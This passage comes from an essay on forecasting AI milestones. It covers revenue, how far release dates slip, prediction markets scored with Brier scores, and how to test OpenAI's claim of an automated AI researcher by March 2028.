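Most forecasters, including Todd, also expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and he thinks they were right. This is what one would expect if the four events happen far apart in time. Someone who doubted in 2025 that agents would soon transform offices has been right so far, but was wrong about the reason if they cited slow technical progress. Revenue is an exception. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

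Some of the forecasts Todd scored were his own, and he drew many of his examples from benchmarks, which suit AI better than most work does. The misses were probably too large for this to explain them.

### From a promise to a release date

Release dates need a different forecasting method because a company decides when to release and can change its mind. The best starting point is how late similar promises have been. Considering the details of the case only after that helps guard against the planning fallacy.

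Eight of the promises listed earlier had dates that let us calculate the slip as a share of the original wait. DeepSeek's R2 and Meta's Behemoth, which hadn't appeared by the end of 2025, bring the total to ten and count as later than all the others. Four of the ten arrived on time or early, and four slipped by about the whole original wait or more. The median slip was about 45% of the wait.

Suppose a developer promises on 1 January to release an agent by 30 June, a wait of 180 days. The ten cases give this first estimate:

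| Released by | Slip | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| 30 June | None | 40% |
| 19 September | 81 days | 50% |
| Late December | Just under 180 days | 60% |

The true chances are probably better, because the list has too many famous delays. The table is still a useful reminder that the company may well be on time, and that if it isn't, the delay may be very long.

The forecaster then adjusts for what is known about the product. If outside testers already have it, as they did with Siri in the summer of 2026, a forecaster might raise the chance of an on-time release from 40% to perhaps 75%. A promise made two weeks ahead deserves more trust than one made a year ahead. A rival's launch can bring the date forward. The chance should be lower if the product depends on unfinished software or scarce chips, or if it works in demonstrations but fails a third of the time. If the model is good at hacking, a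 government review and a limited release could add several weeks.

A forecaster also has to specify whether a limited release counts. Otherwise two people could disagree about whether a forecast of "Alexa+ in March" had come true.

### Prediction markets

Prediction markets provide ready-made forecasts of release dates. In a typical market, a contract pays $1 if a company releases a model by a certain date, so a price of 70 cents implies roughly a 70% chance. But no one seems to have published a measurement of how accurately markets or forecasting platforms have predicted AI release dates.

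Researchers could easily measure a prediction market's accuracy with a common measure called the Brier score. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counting a release as 1 and no release as 0. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. For the ten promises above, always forecasting a 40% chance of an on-time release would score 0.24, so a market would have to do clearly better than that to be worth consulting. The researchers would need to use prices from a fixed time before each deadline, perhaps 60 days, because a launch is easy to forecast the night before.

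The nearest published record, from the annual State of AI Report, covers a wider range of questions. The report has graded 69 of its own year-ahead predictions since 2018, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That is a hit rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for the partial hits. The rate means little without knowing how hard the predictions were, because someone who made only safe predictions could easily score 90%.

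Until somebody does this work, a market price on a release date is best treated as an informed opinion. It may include knowledge from people close to the company, which would make it more accurate than the method above, but nobody has shown by how much.

### March 2028

OpenAI says it is making "strong progress" towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Descriptions of this target vary more than those of the intern. Altman spoke of "a legitimate AI researcher", and Heaven reports that Pachocki imagines a whole research lab inside a data centre. OpenAI's September announcement describes a system that works under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. A system could meet the September description long before it could do the work of a whole research lab.

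If the trend holds and agents' time horizons double every seven months, they should grow from 40 hours in September 2026 to about 260 hours, or a month and a half of work, by the end of March 2028. Doubling every 129 days would give about five months of work, and the latest rate would give nine. An agent might therefore handle a whole research project if a program can check the work.

Choosing a research project is harder for agents than building and running the experiments. OpenAI uses a scheme from Epoch AI to sort its research work into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Agents now do more in all six, but high-level planning is still a minimal part of their output.

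A fair test would give the system a broad research area, a fixed computing budget and several months. It would have to choose a question, design and run the experiments, drop ideas that weren't working, and write up the result. OpenAI would publish every human intervention. Outside researchers would compare the system's work with that of human teams on the same budget, without knowing which was which. The system would pass if these researchers rated its work at least as highly as a typical team's about half the time, and if its improvements worked in a full-sized model. Anthropic's agents, which closed 97% of the gap on a safety problem, wouldn't have passed, because people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules.

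This standard is higher than the one OpenAI used for the intern but lower than a superhuman AI researcher, since OpenAI could meet it and still want to keep its staff. On current trends, OpenAI will probably be able to announce in March 2028 that it has met the target by some definition of its own. It is much less certain that it could pass a test like this one. The company would make its forecast far more informative by publishing the test now.

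OpenAI might also miss the date on purpose. It says it doesn't yet know how to automate AI research fully and safely, and it will slow or stop development if it can't make a system safe enough. Anyone grading the forecast in 2028 will need to know whether OpenAI was unable to build an automated researcher or decided to wait.
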